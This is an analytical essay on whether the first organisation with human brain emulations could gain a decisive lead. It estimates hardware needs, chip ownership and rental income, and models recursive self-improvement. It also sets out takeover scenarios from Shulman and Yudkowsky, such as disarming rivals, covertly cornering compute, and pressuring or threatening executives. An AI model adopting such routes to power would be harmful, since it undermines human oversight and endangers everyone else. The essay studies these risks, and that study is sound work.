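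Shulman's reply is correct as economics, but it applies later than the debate suggests. In Hanson's account, the first sales happen when an emulation costs substantially less than some profession's wages. An emulation can still cost far more at that point than a person needs to live on, so most people can still earn a living and the holder has plenty to gain from trading with them. This reason for restraint would weaken only as costs fell further, though both the holder and everyone else might foresee that.

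Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller, an economist, answered "Yes". He argued that war is rare today mostly because it isn't beneficial, and mentioned the Yanomamö of Brazil, among whom, by his figure, more than a third of men die in warfare. Hanson then agreed that war could benefit those who start it, but said the question was whether there was good reason to think so in this scenario. Shulman expected most groups to begin by disarming everyone else, and to kill only as needed to stop others from developing the same capabilities.

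Hanson gave a better answer four years later in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012). Rich societies contain many retired people who produce little and own a lot. The rest could kill them and take their property, but that would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on. Hanson thought biological humans could hope to become the retirees of a world run by emulations.

The retiree argument works if many powerful parties need the same property law to protect them from each other, because none of them could then rob the humans without alarming the rest. A single organisation that controlled most of the world's computing would need that law much less, because it would have no significant rivals. So the argument gives some reason to think humans would be safe from robbery once the technology has spread, but does little to show that the first holder would let it spread.

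### What renting would prove

Hanson wrote of "selling" emulations without always saying whether customers would get the software or only the work, and in the argument over opportunity cost he treated selling and renting alike. The two bring in similar revenue, but they have very different effects on who ends up in control. The information companies in Yudkowsky's example sell services widely and keep their code, so their customers pay them without gaining the means of production.

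Suppose the holder has hardware for 10,000 emulations, each costing $50,000 a year to run. It keeps 2,000 for its own research and rents out 8,000 at $200,000 a year each. It takes in $1.6 billion, spends $500 million on computing and has $1.1 billion left. That would pay for 22,000 more emulations the following year, so it could have 24,000 in-house researchers and still serve its clients. Even if competition from human workers forced the rental price down to $100,000, it could add 6,000.

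A holder that kept all 10,000 emulations for itself would get five times as much research done in the first year. But it would have to raise $500 million elsewhere, and it could expand its workforce in the second year only by raising more. Renting reduces the holder's early research but can give it a much bigger workforce later. These prices are invented, and buying that much hardware would push its price up. Still, a holder determined to gain control could easily want to rent.

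Shulman's takeover scenario included income from emulated labour. The project would sell its products over the internet without moving the emulations' data anywhere vulnerable, and would spend what was left after paying for computing on improving the emulations. As the emulations' costs fell, even emulated operators on telephone chat lines could fund research. Shulman and Hanson therefore both expected the first holder to earn money this way, so such earnings would not show which of them was right.

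A holder might lose little rent by keeping its fastest emulations for its own research. In his 1994 Extropy essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson pointed out that an emulation would learn an ordinary job mostly by watching and working with colleagues. As long as most of those colleagues were ordinary people, running much faster than them might not be worth the extra hardware. Early clients would therefore mainly want emulations at roughly human speed, and the holder could use the fast ones to improve the emulation software.

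Renting out emulations does reveal that the technology works, which in Hanson's scenario attracts imitators. This may be why Shulman's project sells games and books under another company's name instead of offering emulated lawyers. Rented emulations would also talk to outsiders, and some might know things about the project that would help a competitor. The holder could reduce the risk of leaks by renting out only copies of people who had never worked on the technology.

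Renting out emulations would make the supplier and its clients depend on each other. Hanson hoped that trade would tie emulation firms to everyone else, and a company that lives on rental income has a reason to keep its clients solvent and its government calm. But a client that has dismissed its own engineers would lose more if the service stopped than a supplier with thousands of other clients would. Renting could therefore leave the holder with more power over other firms than it started with, even if it never planned to seize it.

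The first holder would provide better evidence for Hanson's view if it let customers run the software on their own machines, or rented emulations to competitors who would use them to build their own. Either would mean accepting the loss of its monopoly. Hanson's claim that the revenue would be irresistible does not show that the holder would do this, because it could earn much of that revenue by renting emulations for other uses and keep its monopoly.

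### Hanson's later writing

Hanson worked out the market scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), but the book mostly describes a later stage, when many organisations have emulations. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In the 2012 talk he had said he took this approach because economists predict best about supply and demand, and because he wanted to look at the world after it had settled down, leaving aside the initial surprise. He said that first movers might gain, and he did not rule out concentrations of power. A summary of a more recent talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), uses the same supply-and-demand framework and describes a transition lasting less than a decade.

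Hanson assumed competition, so his detailed picture of competing emulations cannot count as evidence that the first holder would compete.

Hanson later sharpened his 2008 concession about a group that makes the last modelling breakthrough when computers are already cheap. *The Age of Em* distinguishes three cases, according to which of the required technologies is ready last. If cheap computers come last, people see the transition coming and many take part. If scanning comes last, people still see it coming, but fewer take part. If cell models come last, the transition is narrow and takes people by surprise. Hanson recommends speeding up research on cell models, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid this third case.

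In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post written after the book, Hanson is more dismissive of sudden breakthroughs. He calls it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights that let it design a general AI far better than everything else, which it might then keep to itself. He argues that mental work is so varied that software for it should improve piece by piece. But he also calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology that should displace most human workers over a short period. He adds that strongly dominant technologies tend to arrive all at once, from one or a few key innovations. If emulation is one of them, his reasons for dismissing a sudden lead in AI do not apply to it.

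The state of the research in 2026 makes the concession more important than Hanson seemed to think. Cell models are further behind than scanning. Computers are not cheap enough yet either, so they could still be the last piece to arrive. But if human emulation takes until the late 2040s or longer, hardware will have decades to improve, and cell models could well arrive last instead.

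## How many fast emulations the world's computers could run, and who could get the computers

If cell models arrive last, the world may already have enough computers to run a great many emulations when the first one works. This existing capacity is usually called a *hardware overhang*. Shulman's takeover scenario depends on an overhang and on the first holder getting control of enough of that hardware. A young company that has just built an emulation might own very little of it.

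### The hardware for one emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an Oxford University technical report, that emulating a human brain at normal speed would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second. The range is so wide because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation must include, which is still unknown. A handful of modern AI chips would be enough for the lowest estimate, but all the AI chips in the world together would be millions of times too slow for the highest.

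Zanichelli and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two levels of detail and estimating the computation required for each. In the more detailed version, a neuron has five compartments, so that its branches can process signals before the cell body adds them up. Each neuron requires about 3.45 million operations a second, so the brain's 86 billion neurons require 3 × 10¹⁷. A synapse requires only 80,000, but a brain has about 170 trillion synapses. The total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it.

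The standard unit for AI hardware is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Most of an H100's advertised speed comes from circuits that multiply large tables of numbers. These suit language models but are little use for the scattered updates in a brain simulation. Without them, the chip performs about 67 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic for one emulation would need 209,000 chips.

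Memory bandwidth is a bigger problem. A simple program updates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond. If each synapse's record is 16 bytes, the chips have to read 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) a second. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so this would need about nine million H100s.

Most of that computation is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so nearly every update occurs when no signal has arrived. An *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating all the change since the last signal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude. That looks too optimistic for neurons as detailed as these, which still need continuous updating. Their 3 × 10¹⁷ operations remain, so the total can fall at most 47-fold. With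 event-driven updates and less precise numbers, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic.

But the chips still have to hold every synapse in memory, even inactive ones. Each synapse's record also has to be longer than 16 bytes if the emulation is to learn, because Zanichelli and colleagues' versions leave out the lasting changes that form new memories. Tracking those changes roughly doubles the record, which brings the total for the whole brain to over 5 petabytes (5,000 terabytes). Storing the numbers less precisely cuts this to about 3.5 petabytes. Leaving out the weakest synapses might cut it to 1 or 2, though nobody has shown that an emulation would still work without them. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs very roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips, most of them needed for their memory.

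A middle figure of 20,000 happens to match Schons's estimate, which assumed much simpler neurons. The true figure could be far higher if a faithful model needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn it might. It could also be far lower. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain at cognitive tasks. But a program that did so need not work like any particular person's brain, so his estimate suggests what shortcuts might achieve more than what emulation would need.

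Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so one emulation running on 20,000 of them would cost about $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

### Why speed is harder to buy than numbers

Running a second copy takes another 20,000 chips, and the two copies don't need to communicate. Speeding up one copy is harder, because the chips running it have to exchange signals with each other.

At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to compute each step of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and at five times human speed they have 20. With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, the chips have only 10 microseconds per step, so they can't finish updating the neurons.

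Five times human speed may be optimistic, because memory traffic also rises with speed. If each synapse receives one signal a second and each update moves 64 bytes, an emulation at human speed moves about 11 petabytes a second. The 20,000 chips could move at most 60 petabytes a second, and much less when the data are scattered across memory. On today's hardware, an emulation would probably run at human speed or a small multiple of it.

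Spreading the brain over more chips would shorten the calculations, but signals would still take time to travel between chips. At 100 times human speed, each simulation step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single round trip on a fast network. At 1,000 times, it lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Signals take milliseconds to cross a living brain, so chips simulating distant regions could exchange signals less often. But at 1,000 times human speed, a millisecond of brain time lasts only a microsecond.

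The largest brain simulations so far have run much slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion simple neurons on 82,944 processing nodes, that ran 578 times slower than real time. The Fudan simulation, at its fastest, ran 65 times slower than real time.

Progress in hardware favours running more emulations over running faster ones. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled, while the rate at which chips can exchange data has grown only 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic and 29-fold for communication.

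Special chips might get around this by putting memory and arithmetic side by side. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, holds 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain would need about 75 such machines for its neurons and more than 1,300 for its synapses. But if fast emulations need special chips, somebody has to manufacture them first, so the world could have a large overhang for emulations at human speed and none for fast ones.

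If the first organisation with emulations ran them on ordinary AI chips, it would be more likely to have a large staff working at a few times human speed than emulations living centuries within months, as in the most dramatic scenarios of 2008. That extreme speed is the part of those scenarios least supported by what is known about hardware.

### What today's chips could run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, the running chips could support 800 emulations at human speed. If hardware needs rise in proportion to speed, and communication between chips somehow poses no problem, all 20 million chips together could run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed.

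The stock has grown since then. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate in 2026, it would now be about 50 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2,500 emulations at human speed.

These counts are also rough because Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by how fast they do simple arithmetic, whereas an emulation mostly needs memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them have as much memory as 20,000 H100s. Arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to hardware's capacity even for AI. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

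If one emulation running at human speed needs 20,000 chips, Shulman's million copies at a thousandfold speedup would need 20 trillion, a million times as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. To run those copies on 1 per cent of the chips sold by then, an organisation would need emulation software 100 million times as efficient.

That is eight orders of magnitude, probably more than the easy savings Hanson had in mind. If shortcuts got an emulation down to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, it could run on about eight H100s, a 2,500-fold saving. The holder would still be short by a factor of 40,000. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, making up the difference would take more than eleven years. That growth may not last, but Shulman's numbers are less absurd for the 2040s than for today.

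Shulman's more modest claim holds up better. He argued that once an emulation costs less to run than a skilled person earns, a large country's server farms could run many millions of copies at human speed. An engineer paid $200,000 for 2,000 hours' work a year costs $100 an hour. At today's prices, an emulation costs $40,000 for an hour of its own time, or $8,000 if it runs at five times human speed on the same chips. Costs therefore have to fall 80-fold to 400-fold before it makes sense to use one.

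Suppose better software, of whatever kind, lets a dollar of computing buy as much engineering work as a dollar of pay. The 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $350 billion a year to rent, so together they could do the work of 1.75 million engineers paid $200,000 a year. Fifty million chips at the same rent per chip could do the work of more than 4 million.

No single organisation would have all of these chips, and anyone who tried to rent them all would drive up the price. But 1 per cent of the 2025 stock would do the work of 17,500 engineers, several times the staff of the billion-dollar project Shulman imagined. The first organisation with emulations would therefore need only a modest share of existing chips, and software that had just become efficient enough, to have a formidable workforce, even without a thousandfold speedup or a million copies.

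### Which technology arrives last

The same holder would be much weaker if computers arrived last. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson distinguishes three possible orders of arrival, which differ partly in how much warning they give. The order also determines how many emulations the first holder can run.

If everything except the hardware is ready, somebody will build an emulation as soon as a slow and extremely expensive one is possible. In Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots", for example, a prestige project spends $300 million to rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Yudkowsky raised the case of an emulation that runs at a hundredth of human speed. It would need a century to do a year of human work, so its owner could hardly use it to take over anything.

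Such a project's wait for better computers would depend on what limits its speed. On the trends in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, a hundredfold improvement takes about 8 years for arithmetic, 20 years for memory traffic and 27 years for communication between chips. Competitors could use that time to catch up, although better software could shorten the wait.

If cell models arrive last, the hardware may already have been running other things for years. As soon as the models work, the organisation that has them can start as many copies as it can find chips for. People following brain emulation might also get little warning, because a field can look stuck for decades before its last problem is solved. A working mouse emulation would be one warning sign, but it might not come long before a human one, because the computers would be ready for both. Schons estimates that a mouse brain with the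 simplest neurons needs only about 20 graphics processors, a thousandth of what a human brain needs.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate the odds of these cases. His program generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing uncertain quantities at random, including the level of detail that emulation requires, the future price of computing, a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the dates at which scanning and neuroscience would be ready. In each future, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met.

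| Last technology to arrive | Main dataset on computing prices | Alternative dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience, including cell models | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |

Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million would buy when emulation first became possible. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, the number was always between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If neuroscience or scanning came last, the number was most often below 1,000, but in a quarter of cases it was in the billions. Those cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a long delay, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. He added that if scanning came last, the world might have many emulations copied from very few brains.

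Sandberg says the results mostly reflect his own guesses, and the table supports this, since the technology most likely to come last changes with the dataset. The model is still useful because it shows how much the first holder's capacity depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. For $1 million, the first holder might not be able to buy even one emulation at human speed, or it might be able to buy thousands.

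Hanson fairly objected on Overcoming Bias that an early version of the model made the price of computing stop falling by about 2040. But removing this price floor would not necessarily make an overhang more likely. In 20 per cent of Sandberg's futures with the main dataset, and 51 per cent with the alternative, emulation never arrived because computing never became cheap enough. Without a floor, many of those futures would eventually achieve emulation, with sufficiently cheap computing as the last requirement to be met.

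At today's prices, running one emulation at human speed for a thousand hours would cost about $40 million. Dozens of companies could afford that, so the cost of computing no longer prevents a demonstration like Miller's. But costs still have to fall at least 80-fold for emulated engineers to be profitable. If working cell models appeared tomorrow, they would lead first to a very expensive demonstration and then to a race to cut costs.

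By the late 2040s, when Schons expects a human emulation, one could cost far less to run than it would today. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, with El Capitan, a leading one of 2024, which has 540 times as much memory. If the memory available for a given rent grew as much over the next twenty years, an emulation would cost about $650,000 a year. Running around the clock, that is $74 an hour, compared with $100 an hour for an engineer. This is a crude extrapolation from two machines, but it suggests that cheap hardware and working cell models could arrive at about the same time. Any delay in the cell models, or any large gain in software efficiency, would then produce an overhang.

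### Who has the chips

The industry uses *AI computing power* to mean specialised chips in data centres, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total by Epoch AI's estimate.

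The companies that make the best-known AI models often own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented.

If a government is involved, the location of the computers also matters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

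While only the first organisation has emulations, no coalition can match its emulated workforce, however little hardware it has. Once others have them, whether the first organisation dominates computing depends on its share of the chips and how much more efficient its software is. With a quarter of the chips, it can match everyone else combined if its software runs three times as many emulations on each chip, and with a tenth of the chips, it needs to run nine times as many.

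| Chips at the end of 2025 | Share of the 20 million sold | Emulations at human speed | Software advantage needed to match everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest US cloud companies | 71% | 710 | None |
| Google | 25% | 250 | 3 times |
| China, all owners | About 10% | 100 | 9 times |
| OpenAI, mostly rented | 9% | 87 | 10 times |
| Anthropic, mostly rented | 6% | 60 | 16 times |

If Hanson was right about the easy early savings, an organisation that has just made emulation affordable could quite plausibly have a tenfold advantage in software. But it would have to keep those savings secret and devote all its chips to emulations. Google could not easily do the latter because, as Epoch AI notes, its fleet is split between its AI laboratory, other internal uses and outside customers who rent it.

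### How a holder could get more

Shulman suggested that a project could get hardware from a government, pay for it with revenue or make private deals with people who control it.

A government could supply the most computing power. If the United States assigned a quarter of the AI chips on its territory to an emulation project, the project would have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If each emulation needed as much computing power as it would today, those chips would run 180 emulations. If an emulated engineer cost as much as a living one, the emulations on those chips would do the work of about 315,000 engineers. A Chinese project could get at most about 2 million chips from inside China, so it would depend more on having better software.

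The government would also have to give up whatever those chips were doing before. In 2026 the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Few governments would make that exchange for one more engineer, but they might for a person whose judgement they trusted more than the AI's, or after better software had let emulations run on far fewer chips.

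Paying for computers out of revenue would be slower. Renting half of the 2025 stock of chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 billion a year, even if the extra demand did not raise the price. OpenAI, whose products have around a billion users, has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. An emulation company with a profit of $1.1 billion, like the one in the earlier rental example, could rent about 63,000 more chips, or 0.3 per cent of the stock.

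With revenue and eager investors, OpenAI increased its computing power 17-fold in two years, by Epoch AI's estimate, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. But Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or elevenfold over two years, so OpenAI's share rose only from about 6 per cent to about 9. The first organisation with fast emulations would have to increase its share far faster than OpenAI, one of the fastest-growing companies in the world, to gain a dominant share within a one-year lead.

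Rapid growth also creates an opportunity, because most of the chips that will exist in a year have not been made yet. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, a buyer who took every new chip would end the year with 60 per cent of the total, even if it started with none. After six months it would have about 37 per cent. This would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the buyer would have to outbid customers who had already placed orders. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

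Fast emulations would not help much with the chip shortage, because they could not speed up the factories. Existing factories could sell the organisation more chips only by selling fewer to other customers, and a company that suddenly wanted most of the world's chips would attract attention long before it had them.

Renting is quicker than buying, and large companies rent computing capacity to their competitors. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 15 per cent of the total sold. An emulation company with enough money could presumably rent capacity too.

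But it would have trouble finding that much capacity at short notice. Miller assumed that owners would have spare off-peak computing and be glad to rent it out. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A new customer would mostly have to outbid existing ones. An emulation project backed by a cloud company would have an advantage, since it could take over chips that its parent already owned.

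Shulman also imagined a project secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. It might offer them a share of the gains, convince them that its aims were good, or threaten them. Agreements with just five companies would now cover most of the world's AI chips. But those companies would be harder to convince than Shulman supposed. He thought an anonymous project could prove what it had by producing complex, original text on demand, but in 2026 any good language model can do that.

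Running emulations at this scale would also be hard to keep secret. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, slightly more than a kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. One emulation would therefore use about 22 megawatts, the same as 17,000 American homes, and a thousand would use 22 gigawatts. More efficient software would reduce the power each emulation needs, but an organisation seeking dominance would use the spare power to run more of them.

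Data centre owners would know how much hardware their tenant was using, even if they could not see what it was running. Several have their own AI laboratories. If they guessed that the tenant had working emulations, they could demand a share of the technology before renting the tenant more chips.

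## Whether an early lead would grow or leak away

An organisation with a small share of the world's chips can match everyone else only while its software is far better than theirs. How long that lasts depends on how quickly its emulations improve their own software and how quickly rivals learn to do the same.

### Shulman's growth model

In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman described the improvement with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulations. The hardware, *h*, is how many units of computing the project has, and the efficiency, *e*, is how many emulated researchers one unit can run. The project therefore has *h* × *e* researchers, who each add one researcher-year to *s* every year:

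d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Efficiency depends on *s* because research improves it. Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run, and wrote that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would set off "an immediate explosion". That is misleading, because the shape of *e*(*s*) determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and extra hardware only changes how quickly this happens. With ten times the hardware, a project reaches every value of *s* in a tenth of the time, so progress that would have petered out over ten years would do so in one.

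A simple function to try is *e* = *k* · *s*^*a*, where *k* is a constant and *a* measures the returns to research. Doubling *s* makes emulations 1.4 times as efficient if *a* is 0.5, twice as efficient if *a* is 1, and 2.8 times as efficient if *a* is 1.5.

Suppose two projects have equal hardware, the follower starts a year after the leader, and neither learns anything from the other. Choose units so that each project starts with *s* = 1 and at first adds to *s* at a rate of 1 a year. After *t* years of work, a project has:

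- *s* = (1 + *t*/2)² if *a* is 0.5
- *s* = exp(*t*), which is 2.7-fold growth every year, if *a* is 1
- *s* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)² if *a* is 1.5

The table shows how many researchers the leader has for each one the follower has.

| Time since the follower started | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 11 months | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2,200 |
| 9 years | 1.1 | 2.7 | – |

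In all three columns, the follower reaches each level of *s* exactly one year after the leader. The advantage this one-year lead gives depends on *a*. When *a* is below 1, the advantage shrinks towards nothing, even though nobody has copied or stolen anything. When *a* is above 1, it keeps growing. With *a* at 1.5, the formula gives the leader infinitely many researchers two years after it started. No real project would get that far, but one might grow a great deal before something stopped it.

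If the leader also has twice as much hardware as the follower and *a* is 0.5, its researchers eventually outnumber the follower's by four to one. The extra chips double the number of researchers, and the better software those extra researchers write doubles it again. If *a* is instead 1, the leader's advantage grows 2.7-fold every year. If *a* is 1.5, the leader reaches the infinite point after one year, just as the follower is starting.

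Extra hardware can just as easily cancel a one-year head start. A follower with twice the leader's hardware makes the same progress in half the time, so it catches up a year after it starts, whatever the value of *a*, unless the leader has already reached runaway growth. With ten times the hardware, it catches up in about six weeks. A young company that was first to make emulations work would be vulnerable to a rival like Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips.

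### Leads of a day and of fifty minutes

Five days after Shulman's post, Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" gave two examples of how short a decisive lead might be. In one, several states are racing to develop emulations, and one team has working emulations of researchers a day before the other teams, whose emulations still have seizures and memory faults. The leading team's emulations run at 10,000 times human speed and start fixing their own remaining problems. An hour gives them about a year to think, which might be enough to reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them more than ten years, after which they might run at a million times human speed and start making themselves more intelligent.

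In the other example, everyone already has emulations running at 10,000 times human speed. One state finds a way to make its own think 50 per cent faster, 50 minutes before its rivals do. In those 50 minutes the rivals' emulations live through about a year, and the leader's through a year and a half. Yudkowsky supposed that the leader's emulations might use the extra half-year to find another couple of 50 per cent improvements. Two more would make them 3.4 times as fast as at the start.

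Both examples assume molecular nanotechnology, machines that build products atom by atom. It would supply extremely fast computers, and Yudkowsky guessed that about a cubic metre of them, drawing a megawatt, would be enough. It would also let a state rebuild its equipment almost at once, so a better chip design could be in use within minutes, without the wait for a new factory. Yudkowsky said he did not really believe in this scenario.

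Without nanotechnology, the speed advantage is much less alarming. Today's hardware might run an emulation at about five times human speed at best. At that speed, an emulation would do just over four hours of thinking in 50 minutes, and a year's worth in 73 days.

The examples depend on a more general idea that applies even without nanotechnology. In an earlier post, Yudkowsky pointed out that most groups get nearly all their technological progress from outside. If a group makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by only half a per cent. A group that makes all its own progress gets the full 50 per cent, and the gain feeds into the next improvement. An emulation project could be nearly self-sufficient in software but still depend on the rest of the world for chips.

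The growth model can describe the three technological landscapes that Yudkowsky distinguished in reply to Hanson. Technology is smooth if *a* is below 1, because a head start then matters less and less. It is steep if *a* is above 1, and groups can then stay level only by pooling their results, which gives them all the same *s*. A cliff is a sudden jump in *e*. If a single discovery cuts the computing an emulation needs by a factor of a hundred, the group that makes it has a hundred times as many researchers per chip until another group finds it too. Earlier sharing does not prevent this, because the groups can be exactly level until the day of the discovery.

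### What AI research suggests about returns

Nobody can measure *a* for emulations because none exist. The nearest evidence comes from AI software, where researchers call the same quantity the returns to research effort. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the ratio of growth in AI software efficiency to growth in research effort at 1.07. This is very close to 1, the boundary between progress slowing down and running away. AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while the staff of the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli lists include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision,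 and 1.89 for language models. All but one of the published ranges extend to 1 or below.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that AI does all AI research, that returns are at the upper end of this evidence (about 1.4 on average), and that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. They calculate that each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and that after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

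Their calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since people working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed, and returns stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such a process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

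Tadepalli argues that runaway AI progress requires two things: efficiency must improve fast enough, and AI must keep taking over tasks that only people could do before, or those tasks will hold everything else back. An emulated researcher could do whatever the original did at a keyboard, so a project with emulations would largely meet the second condition from the start. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency improves fast enough in 56 per cent of cases, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent.

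The estimates are harder to apply to a project with a fixed stock of hardware, because they come from years in which laboratories were also getting far more computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent gains from research may have come from the extra chips, in which case such a project would see lower returns. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true returns could be higher.

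The possible efficiency gains are also limited. The 2,500-fold efficiency gain that would let an emulation run on eight chips is only about eleven doublings. To go further, the emulations would have to find something other than a more efficient way of running the same brain, such as a new design for a mind.

Hanson expected the easy early savings to give way quickly to much harder ones. In the growth model, that means *a* is high at first and then low. The leader would pull far ahead, then slow down when it reached the hard part while the others caught up. But a temporary gap could be dangerous. If a thousandfold saving came easily, the leader could have a thousand times as many emulations per chip as anyone else for most of its one-year lead. It could then match the rest of the world with only 0.1 per cent of the chips.

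### Work that more copies cannot speed up

Shulman's equation includes only researchers, but researchers also need to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to runaway progress in AI software. If every advance requires experiments that use a lot of computing, then extra researchers on the same chips will eventually be able to do nothing but wait for computing time.

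In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with more researchers can manage with less computing. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra researchers are almost useless without more chips. There is not yet enough evidence to determine which model is right.

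The more optimistic model seems more accurate for emulations. AI experiments need more computing power over time because each generation of AI is bigger than the last. An emulation project would keep testing the same brain, so each efficiency gain would reduce the computing power needed for the next test. Computing power would be scarcest at the start. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, a project with a million chips could run only 50, and each one used as a test subject would mean one fewer doing research.

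Testing time is a bigger obstacle. Hanson's projects would check an emulation's sanity after each shortcut, but some faults might appear only after months of experience. Suppose a proper test takes one subjective year. At five times human speed, it lasts 73 days, so the project can fit in only five rounds of testing before a one-year lead runs out. Running more copies would let it test many shortcuts in each round but would not shorten the round. If each round doubled emulations' efficiency, five rounds would give a 32-fold gain. Tenfold gains would give a total of 100,000-fold, but Hanson's easy savings might run out before then.

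Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the length of a round matters more than most growth models assume. Ord calls this the *generation time*, the time from one improved system to the next. The runaway growth in the table's last column is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it stays fixed, progress can still be extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

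Emulations could shorten their own generation time by running faster. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes less than nine hours. But more copies are much easier to buy than more speed, so Shulman's loop increases the number of researchers more easily than the speed at which they can learn from their mistakes.

Laboratory work would be slower still. If a project had to improve its models of how neurons learn, it might need to grow new neurons in a dish, and these take one to three months to mature. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a way to allow for such limits, which is to calculate research effort by raising thinking and physical inputs each to a power and multiplying the results. If the exponent for thinking were 0.6, a thousandfold increase in thinking with the same laboratories would raise research effort only 63-fold. The paper also allows for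 fixed delays of a few years before extra research leads to better technology. Such a delay would outlast any lead Hanson considered plausible.

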